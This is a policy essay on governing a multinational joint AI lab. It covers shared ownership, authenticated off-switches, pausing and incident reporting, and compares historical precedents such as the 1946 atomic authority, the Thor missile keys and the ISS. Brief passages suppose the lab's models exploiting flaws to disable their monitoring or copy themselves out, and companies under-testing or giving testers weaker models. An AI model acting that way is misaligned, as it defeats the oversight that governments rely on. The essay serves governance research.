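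Blonski and Herbold (2024), in *Partnerships based on Joint Ownership*, define joint ownership as a veto for every owner, much like the one-member rule for a lab. In their numerical example, two partners who cooperate fully gain 17 per period between them. If they separate, one of them can earn 9 with the asset elsewhere, so together they lose 8 per period. Joint owners who separate must also pay to haggle over who keeps the asset, which gives patient partners more reason to stay together. Blonski and Herbold cite Brexit as a case in which the number of issues to settle made leaving very expensive.

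Their result depends on what happens after a quarrel. Halonen-Akatwijuka assumes that the partners keep dealing with each other on worse terms. In the same example, they then lose 6 per period if one partner owns the asset and only 3 if they own it jointly, so sole ownership supports cooperation better. The loss is larger under sole ownership because the owner is tempted to spend effort making the asset more useful outside the partnership. In a joint lab, the host might do this by training its own staff to run the site alone.

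Some of the assumptions behind joint ownership fit a lab well. Members would expect to work together for years, and their payments for chips would be fairly inelastic because the treaty would fix them. Splitting the key to the weights would mean that a breakdown could harm every member, since in Forethought's design any four founders could leave everyone without a usable model. A member that extorted money from its partners would still need their signatures the following year. These are good reasons to expect ordinary extortion to be less common than a single round of bargaining suggests.

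But a successful captor would not need its partners the next year, so the argument applies only weakly to capture. A breakdown would also hurt members unequally. The United States could fall back on its own AI companies and half of the lab's compute, while a member with no other source of frontier AI might lose all access to it. Members would also face pressure to renegotiate quickly, because idle chips are expensive. Halonen-Akatwijuka finds that renegotiation weakens the punishment for cheating, though joint ownership is still best over a wide range of conditions.

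Members can apply different ownership rules to different assets of the lab. In *Reputation and Ownership of Public Goods*, Halonen-Akatwijuka and Pafilis find that common ownership, under which no owner can restrict another's access, works best for public goods when investment is inelastic. A lab could place its safety findings under common ownership and keep joint control of the chips and weights. No member could then withhold safety research as a bargaining tool.

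The charter could also make the power to disable the lab conditional. Hart describes venture-capital contracts that give investors control if a company's earnings fall below a set level and let the founder keep more control if the company does well. Members of a lab could likewise leave their switch keys with an independent custodian, who would release them only after a listed event such as a refused inspection. Until such an event, nobody could use the switch as a threat. But a captor would try to avoid the listed events and would have a strong incentive to bribe or arrest the custodian.

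### Keeping out thieves but not members

Sabotage between rivals depends on security staying within the narrow range that Barnett and Scher describe, strong enough to stop criminals but not governments. The range is even narrower for a joint lab, which must also keep out governments that are not members. Forethought's draft treaty counts a model as secure only if even a state-level cyberattack cannot steal it. A member that wanted to disable the lab by hacking would therefore need better hackers than any state outside. If China stayed out, the United States might meet that condition, but New Zealand would not. Defences that stopped Chinese hackers would also stop those of most members, so no level of security would keep China out and still let those members disable the lab by hacking.

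The band also narrows as AI improves. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that capable AI hackers could spread widely and make it easier for rogue groups to cause a catastrophe. If criminals nearly match governments at hacking, the lab must strengthen its defences, which will shut out more of its members. The lab's own models might also find a flaw that a member was saving for an emergency, and use it to disable their monitoring or copy themselves elsewhere.

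However, stopping a lab and stealing from it often require different kinds of access. A member's ability to cut a power line doesn't make the lab's weights easier to copy. A member could also plant poisoned training data on the public internet, a method Barnett and Scher mention, without entering the lab's systems. But a member that wants to tamper with the weights or read the lab's research plans has to get into the systems that hold its secrets. The conflict with security is therefore sharpest for spying and covert tampering, which are low on the escalation ladder and less likely than a missile strike to start a war.

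An authenticated off-switch, which obeys only commands with the right signatures, avoids much of this conflict. The lab can receive the commands over a link that can physically carry data only inward. Someone who stole the signing keys could use them to stop the machines but not to copy anything. The lab can still repair every other flaw it finds.

The keys would still attract rival states that wanted to stop the lab and criminals who wanted a ransom. If thieves had a 5% chance per year of stealing any given member's key, they would have a 40% chance of getting at least one of ten, but only about a 1% chance of getting three. The software that checks the signatures is another weak point. It would run on every chip, so an intruder who found a flaw in it might be able to do more than stop the machines.

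Members also need information from the lab to know when to stop it, which a link that only carries commands inward cannot provide. They could add an outgoing link limited to a thousand bits a second. That is fast enough for routine figures on electricity and chip use, but the two-terabyte model described earlier would take about 500 years to leak. However, a page of text explaining a better training algorithm would leak in less than half a minute.

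An off-switch fully resolves the conflict only if members trust it enough to give up other means of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja say that verification could eventually supplement spying and sabotage, but they do not claim it could replace them. With the hardware available in 2026, a member would have good reason to fear that the host could disconnect the switch, and so to keep a secret way in. If all ten members did this, outsiders and the lab's own AI would have ten hidden weaknesses to look for.

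### Pausing work and reporting trouble

Rival developers find it hard to pause because each suspects that the other will continue. In a joint lab, a single switch could stop everyone's work at once, and members with inspectors on the site could confirm it. Forethought thinks the ability to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable during an intelligence explosion. Barnett and Scher want states to build the means of halting AI development before they agree on whether to use it. They argue that even people who doubt AI could escape human control would find it useful against terrorism and international instability. A member that would reject an immediate pause might therefore accept a switch, and regular tests of the switch would make stopping seem less drastic.

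But members may hesitate to pause the lab if they aren't sure they can restart it. Under a licence that needs eight of ten signatures, any three members could keep the lab idle until the others met their demands. A member that wanted a one-month pause for safety tests might vote against it for fear of losing a year. This is another reason for pauses to end automatically unless a quorum extends them.

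The switch could also make members bolder. If a training run has a 10% chance of turning dangerous and members believe they could stop it in time nine times out of ten, they will put the risk at 1%. If the switch works only half the time, the actual risk is 5%. Without a switch, they might refuse to start the run. Still, a working switch would let them start cautiously, learn from the early results and stop if necessary, which may be safer than deciding everything beforehand.

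The lab's managers may be less willing to report trouble if they expect a shutdown. Suppose a manager would lose 10 units of pay and career prospects in a shutdown, and half of all serious warnings lead to one. A manager who reports a warning then loses 5 units on average. If the members discover one concealed warning in five, a manager who considers only these losses will stay silent unless the penalty for concealment is above 25 units. If every warning instead led to a short pause in which the manager lost 1 unit, any penalty above 5 units would be enough to make reporting the better choice. Members are therefore likely to hear about more warnings if their first response is mild.

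A manager can also hide trouble without lying. Barnett and Scher describe how a company might do this by putting little effort into testing for dangerous abilities, giving outside testers a weaker version of the model, or skipping a test altogether. They also ask whether companies would tell the government about signs of danger, and what would make them more likely to. They pose these as research questions about private companies and offer no findings on how managers behave.

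No frontier lab has operated under a shutdown switch controlled by several governments, so there seems to be no direct evidence on whether the threat of a shutdown would make more managers keep quiet about problems than it would make careful. A useful study would compare how often similar labs report problems when regulators can close them and when regulators can only fine them. But the number of reports alone would not settle the question, because a lab that reports fewer problems may be safer or more secretive.

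A joint lab could reduce the fear of reporting by borrowing from aviation. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot files a report within ten days. Engineers at a joint lab could similarly report in confidence to a safety office with staff from every member. The comparison is imperfect because a pilot's report seldom threatens the whole airline, whereas an engineer would know that a sufficiently alarming report could close the lab.

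## Precedents: shared assets that partners could disable or seize

States have shared dangerous or valuable machinery before, and some planned for the possibility that a partner might seize it or switch it off. The closest precedent for a joint AI lab is a 1946 plan for the plants that make material for atomic bombs.

### The atomic authority of 1946

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee on the control of atomic energy under his deputy, Dean Acheson. Its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and the public official David Lilienthal, finished *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* in March. They thought that neither a promise to renounce the bomb nor inspection of national plants would make anyone safe. They proposed instead a new UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, that would control uranium mining, run every plant that could produce bomb material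 and do all research on explosives. States could run less dangerous reactors under licence.

The consultants also planned for the authority's failure. Its charter would spread the plants and stockpiles among nations to keep a strategic balance, in case the UN collapsed or a host seized those on its soil. If one host seized its plants, other nations could take over similar plants inside their own borders and would be at no disadvantage. The consultants relied on this balance rather than armed defense, since any UN guard would be "little more than a token" against the host's army. The authority would therefore choose host countries for strategic reasons, not by the price of electricity, though each host could decide where on its territory a plant should go.

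This backstop differs from an off-switch because the other nations would have matched the captor's plants rather than stopped them. To give those nations time, the authority would keep stockpiles small, design its plants to pose as little danger as possible and "denature" its uranium and plutonium to make them hard to turn into bombs. The consultants estimated that a captor would then need a year or more to build enough weapons to affect a war, and that the seizure itself would be an unmistakable warning. However, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that denaturing in this sense is not technically possible, though people at the time believed it was.

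If one nation seizes a shared nuclear plant, the others can respond effectively by taking over their own, because a short delay matters little with bombs. Suppose they do so a month after the seizure, and every plant then needs a year to produce its first bomb and makes one a month after that. When the captor has twelve bombs, each of the others has eleven. A month's delay matters more if the captor has seized one of several equal AI sites and a site's abilities double every month during an intelligence recursion. The captor then stays twice as capable as any other site for as long as the doubling lasts. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a related difference between AI and nuclear technology. Once a state has enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and retaliate, more of them add little, but nobody has found a similar plateau for AI.

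The balance would also have come late, because in 1946 all the large plants were in the United States and the authority would have needed years to build others. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured American readers that if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would still be in a favourable position, which Soviet readers could also see. If a joint AI lab began in one member's existing data centres, the other members would have to accept a similar period of weakness, and they might reasonably want the off-switch to be ready before the lab starts operating.

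### Baruch's penalties and the failure of the talks

President Truman gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, kept the idea of distributing the plants but emphasised punishment much more. Baruch thought a country that seized a plant might build a bomb in twelve months, or perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret. He wanted penalties fixed in advance, as immediate and certain as possible, for a list of offences that included seizing one of the authority's plants.

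The same list included "willful interference with the activities of the Authority". Sabotage by a worried member would presumably have counted as this, even if the member was trying to stop someone who had seized control. If the founders of a joint AI lab want members to keep the power to disable it, the charter has to say when using that power is lawful.

Any of the five great powers could veto a penalty in the UN Security Council. Baruch's most controversial demand was that no state be able to use the veto to protect itself after breaking the atomic treaty. Delegates privately called this "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the Secretary of Commerce, Henry Wallace, objected instead that the veto made no difference. If a great power broke the treaty, the other signatories would be free to do whatever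 they thought necessary, including going to war, despite a veto.

The critics seem to have been right that the voting rule was not the main difficulty. A lawful penalty might have persuaded hesitant states to take part, but somebody still had to be willing to carry it out. After a discussion with Oppenheimer in April 1946, John Hancock, a member of Baruch's team, wrote that it would greatly strain America's "moral fibre" to attack with atomic bombs because another country had broken the rules. He called this the crux of the issue. Switching off chips would require much less of a government than an atomic attack.

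The Commission adopted its report, which included Baruch's proposals, on 30 December 1946. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote did not settle the matter, because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. According to an official American history published by OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, the plan was a dead letter by early 1947, although token debate continued into 1948.

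Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning any of several causes would have been enough. One cause was the order of the steps. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium while the United States kept its bombs, so the Americans could have completed the survey and then withdrawn. The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order by requiring states to destroy all atomic weapons, which then meant American weapons, within three months of the treaty taking effect. It also kept the veto.

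Another cause was disagreement over inspection. The United States could not trust an agreement without extensive access to Soviet territory, which the Soviet leadership regarded as a threat in itself. Neither government wanted an agreement very much, either. Many American officials relied on the bomb to make up for a shrinking army in Europe and expected their monopoly to last for years. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, uses Stalin's papers to show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely and even added a proposal for permanent inspection bodies. Holloway does not conclude from this that they thought an agreement possible or desirable. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for the Soviet Union, said forty years later that he was certain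 Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

Nobody tested the idea of spreading the plants, so none of this counts against it. The episode suggests, though, that such arrangements are hardest to negotiate when one party already has the decisive technology and another is close behind. States that wanted a joint AI lab would probably do better to agree on its last safeguard before anyone had a large lead. Zaidi and Dafoe would add the complication that governments in 1946 owned the technology they were bargaining over, whereas private companies develop most frontier AI.

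### Two keys for sixty missiles

Britain and the United States built a system that neither could operate alone. Between 1959 and 1963, Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles, each with a range of 1,500 miles and a warhead about a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000), British airmen manned the missiles, American officers kept custody of the warheads, and each country held a key. The British key started the launch sequence and the American key armed the warhead, so either government could prevent a launch by withholding its key.

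Many other nuclear arrangements between Britain and the United States relied on promises. The Murphy-Dean Agreement of June 1958, the subject of *A matter of joint decision*, set out how the two countries would consult before using American nuclear forces based in Britain. The Thor keys added a physical check to a similar understanding. British ministers had wanted the keys partly for that reason, because the Labour opposition was attacking the ministers for having too little control over American weapons on British soil.

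The physical controls weakened as the missiles became operational. Under the first plan, the Americans would have stored the warheads separately, which gave them real custody, but each missile would have taken 24 to 57 hours to prepare. British intelligence expected only about 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. In May 1960 the two governments decided to keep the warheads on the missiles, cutting the time to 15 minutes. A memorandum to the American Secretary of State pointed out that the United States would then control the warheads only by holding one of two keys, and that Britain could claim custody on the same grounds. A joint AI lab would face the same kind of pressure, because short licences and frequent signatures slow the work down and there would always be a good operational reason to relax them.

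The keys were also less reliable than they looked. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway. American engineers fixed the fault in all the missiles. Britain later learned that a certain combination of accidents could previously have launched many American missiles simultaneously. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways round the dual control was "a game we all played", apparently to improve it. Twigge and Scott think it possible that British crews could have armed their missiles without American consent in a crisis. They find it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British, because only one American serviceman took part in a launch. The two keys were formally equal, but the arrangement favoured the side with more people on site, which in a joint lab would usually be the host.

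The most severe test came during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The head of Britain's bomber force, Kenneth Cross, had 59 of the 60 Thor missiles brought to 15 minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the Americans, although he knew that their officers on the bases would report it. One partner could therefore take every step towards a launch except the last without the other. On 26 October, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan made President Kennedy an offer to immobilise the missiles under UN supervision, so that the Soviet Union could withdraw its missiles from Cuba without losing face. Kennedy promised to look into it, but Twigge and Scott found no sign that he took any interest. Britain had already decided that summer to retire the Thors, and the last of them went in August 1963.

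Nobody ever launched a Thor from its British bases, and neither government seems to have had to refuse its key. The case shows that two states can build and live with a physical veto, but it is weaker evidence that a veto deters capture. A missile is safest when idle, and both governments wanted the Thors idle on ordinary days, so a missing key did not interfere with their normal use. Members want a joint AI lab to keep running, and the same two-key rule would let either partner stop useful work at any time. Britain and the United States were also close allies with a common enemy, and neither would have dominated the other by seizing sixty missiles that were soon obsolete.

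### The International Space Station

The partners in the International Space Station kept it running even after some of them became hostile to each other. The United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada have kept crews there since 2000. The American part supplies most of the electricity and holds the station steady with heavy gyroscopes. The Russian part has engines that take over when the gyroscopes reach their limits. These engines also raise the station's orbit, which slowly sinks because of drag from the upper atmosphere. Either the United States or Russia could have made the station very hard to operate by withdrawing its part.

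On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States announced new sanctions. Dmitry Rogozin, the head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, asked on social media who would save the International Space Station from an uncontrolled fall onto the United States or Europe if cooperation ended. In April he said that normal relations between the partners would be possible only if the sanctions were lifted completely. Both statements used the station as leverage in a dispute unrelated to it.

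Russia did not carry out the threat, and the sanctions stayed. An American astronaut came home in a Russian capsule on 30 March, as planned. In July President Putin replaced Rogozin, and on the same day NASA and Roscosmos agreed to keep carrying each other's crews. Rogozin's successor, Yuri Borisov, announced later that month that Russia would leave the project "after 2024", without giving a date. In April 2023 NASA said that Russia had committed to the station until 2028.

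Russia most likely didn't carry out its threat to abandon the International Space Station because it had no other station and its cosmonauts were living on this one. Leaving would have hurt the United States without helping the Russian army or forcing an end to sanctions. The threat was also easy to foresee, and NASA responded by reducing its dependence on Russia, which weakens any further threat. In June 2022 an American cargo ship raised the station's orbit for the first time in regular service, and a SpaceX capsule did so in November 2024.

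The station's history is encouraging evidence about the risk of extortion in a joint AI lab. Russia had a real stake in the station, made public threats, got nothing for them and went on cooperating through a major war in Europe. The case is weak evidence about capture, because whoever took sole control of the station would have gained an expensive laboratory that they could not easily run or use to dominate anyone else. Russia might have acted quite differently if it had expected the station's continued operation to make the United States unassailable.

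### Chip-making machines in Taiwan

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch company ASML and the chipmaker TSMC could disable the world's most advanced chip-making machines if China invaded Taiwan, and that ASML could force a shutdown remotely. South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* and Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready* carried the story, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The machines sell for more than €200 million each and need regular servicing and updates from ASML, their only maker.

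American officials asked what would happen to ASML's chipmaking machines in Taiwan if China invaded, and ASML reassured the Dutch government that it could switch them off. TNW (2024) adds that the shutdown might work through the software updates used in maintenance, and that ASML declined to comment. Nobody has publicly demonstrated the shutdown, and China has not invaded, so it is unclear whether it would work or whether the prospect has influenced anyone in Beijing. The Chinese government wants Taiwan for reasons that go far beyond its chip factories, so losing the machines would probably be one of many drawbacks of an invasion.

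This case is technically closer to a joint AI lab than the missiles or the space station are. The machines are expensive, hard to replace and could be an important strategic resource for a captor. An invader could cut the factory's outside connections before the command arrived, much as a captor could isolate a data centre. But the invader would then have to run extremely delicate machines without their maker's engineers, spare parts or updates, and output would probably decline. This dependence is harder to remove than a hidden switch. Data-centre chips need much less attention once installed, so members of a joint lab would have to add the dependence deliberately, for instance through expiring licences.

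The arrangement also differs in who decides. TSMC owns the machines, and two companies can reportedly stop them. Both are under pressure from governments that have no vote in either company. If a joint lab's chips came from one manufacturer, that manufacturer, or the state whose law it obeys, might have a similar power regardless of what the lab's charter said about a quorum.

### Uranium enrichment with Iran

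Iran's part-ownership of a foreign uranium enrichment plant shows how little a share may be worth without physical control. Enrichment plants can make fuel for power stations or, with further processing, material for bombs. In the mid-1970s Iran lent France $1 billion and acquired an indirect stake of about 10% in Eurodif, a multinational enrichment plant in southern France. After the revolution of 1979 Iran cancelled its orders and asked for its money back. When it later wanted uranium, France refused to deliver any, and did not need to seize anything to do so because the plant was on French territory. The two governments settled the debt in 1991, but Iran never received fuel from the plant.

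Iranian officials have often cited this as a reason to enrich uranium at home. In 2005 President Ahmadinejad offered foreign governments and companies a partnership in Iran's own programme. From 2006 John Thomson, a former British diplomat, and Geoffrey Forden of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued for a multinationally owned plant on Iranian soil. They said that foreign staff working there every day would make secret diversion much harder.

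The foreign partners would then have been in the same position as Iran at Eurodif, with a share of a plant that another state's police could enter. The "black box" terms used at some existing plants are a partial remedy. Under these terms, the European consortium Urenco and its partners supply centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate uranium, to plants in the United States and France, but the host's staff may not learn how the machines work. This makes the centrifuges hard to copy, but a host could still seize the ones it has and run them until they wear out.

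American and Iranian negotiators again discussed a regional enrichment consortium in the spring of 2025. Iran insisted on enriching uranium on its own soil, which the United States rejected. In June the United States bombed Iran's existing plants. The talks had other obstacles, but the disagreement over location was essentially about who could seize the plant. A joint AI lab that includes rivals would also have to settle who could seize it.

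### The liberum veto

For more than a century, any one deputy in the Sejm, the parliament of Poland-Lithuania, could end a session by objecting to a measure. This power was called the liberum veto (Latin for "I freely forbid"). Because the Sejm treated all the laws of a session as a single whole, one objection could also cancel everything the deputies had already agreed. In 1652 a Lithuanian deputy, Władysław Siciński, refused to let a session run beyond its normal limit and left, and the others accepted that this had ended it. In 1669 a deputy broke up a session before its time was up, and in 1688 the Sejm broke up before electing a speaker.

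The rule was meant to let a single honest deputy protect everyone's liberty. The nobles who elected the deputies feared that a king might bribe or frighten a majority and make himself an absolute ruler, as kings elsewhere in Europe were doing. Supporters of a one-member off-switch make much the same argument about capture of a joint lab.

A single dishonest deputy could also stop everything. Great landowners had deputies who depended on them break up sessions that favoured their rivals. Russia, Prussia, France and other powers paid for vetoes, often to keep the country from raising taxes for a larger army. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763, only one Sejm managed to pass any laws. The large number of deputies made a broken-up session much more likely. If each of about 170 deputies independently had only a 1% chance of breaking up a given session, the chance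 that at least one would do so would have been about 82%. With ten deputies it would have been less than 10%.

Historians disagree about how much harm the veto did. In the nineteenth century, scholars in Kraków tended to blame the country's fall on its own institutions, with the veto prominent among them. Scholars in Warsaw gave more weight to the aggression of its neighbours, who divided the whole country among themselves between 1772 and 1795, and pointed to the reforms under way before it fell. Others have seen the veto more as a symptom of powerful patrons' influence. A deputy could defy the whole chamber only because such a patron protected him, and these patrons would have had other ways to obstruct a government with little money and few soldiers. Local assemblies also took over some of the work the Sejm could not do.

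The nobles could also get round the veto by forming a confederation, a sworn league whose assemblies decided by majority vote. Reformers used this procedure to pass the constitution of 3 May 1791, which abolished the veto. Foreign powers had used it in 1773, when a confederated Sejm approved the first partition over the objections of a few deputies, with Russian, Prussian and Austrian troops in the country. So the veto failed when its defenders most needed it, and majority rule gave no protection either once foreign armies had arrived. In 1768 Russia had made Poland-Lithuania guarantee the veto, which is consistent with the view that outsiders benefited most from it.

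A joint AI lab would have far fewer members, and bribing a government is harder than bribing a country gentleman. A short pause that ends automatically would also do less harm than losing two years of legislation. The closest parallel is a member with little stake in the lab, whom a rival could pay to stop the lab's machines instead of hacking them.

### How the cases compare

The table compares the cases on four points that bear on whether partners would use a power to disable and whether that power would deter a captor. The entries are rough judgements.

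| Case | Could partners rebuild it? | Lasting advantage for a captor | Would partners see a disablement or refusal? | Other ties between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic authority, 1946 | In years, but each major power would have its own plants | Possibly, if others were slow to respond | The plan relied on everyone seeing a seizure | Wartime allies turning into enemies |
| Thor missiles | Yes, and both had other weapons | Very little | Yes, a partner would know at once | Very close alliance |
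| Space station | Not for many years | None | Yes | Few left by 2022 |
| Chip-making machines | In years, and only with ASML's help | Some, while the machines kept working | Yes, though it might look like a breakdown | Extensive trade |
| Eurodif | In years | Fuel, and potentially bomb material | Yes | Poor after 1979 |
| The Sejm | The next session was usually two years away | None for the deputy, more for foreign powers | Yes, though not always who had paid | Citizens of one state |

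How much a party stood to lose is a better explanation of whether it used the power than how well it got on with its partners. Russia and the United States were close to open hostility in 2022, yet neither disabled the space station, and Russia would have lost its only station by doing so. The deputies in the Sejm broke up session after session even though they were fellow citizens, and a deputy who took a bribe lost almost nothing of his own. France also gave up little by withholding its uranium from Iran. Six cases chosen for their relevance cannot prove a rule, but they are consistent with the argument that every holder of an off-switch should have a large stake in the lab.

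Visibility mattered most in the 1946 atomic plan, because the other nations' response depended on a clear signal, such as soldiers entering a plant. A secret training run would be much harder to see from outside. If members of a joint AI lab relied, as the atomic plan did, on matching whoever seized the shared asset, they might not know when the race had begun.

The precedents help least in the column on lasting advantage. Where partners held a shared asset for years, whoever seized it would have gained little, so the partners' restraint does not show that a threat of disablement can deter a state that expects to dominate the others. Only the atomic authority was meant for a danger that large, and the governments needed to build it never agreed to do so.
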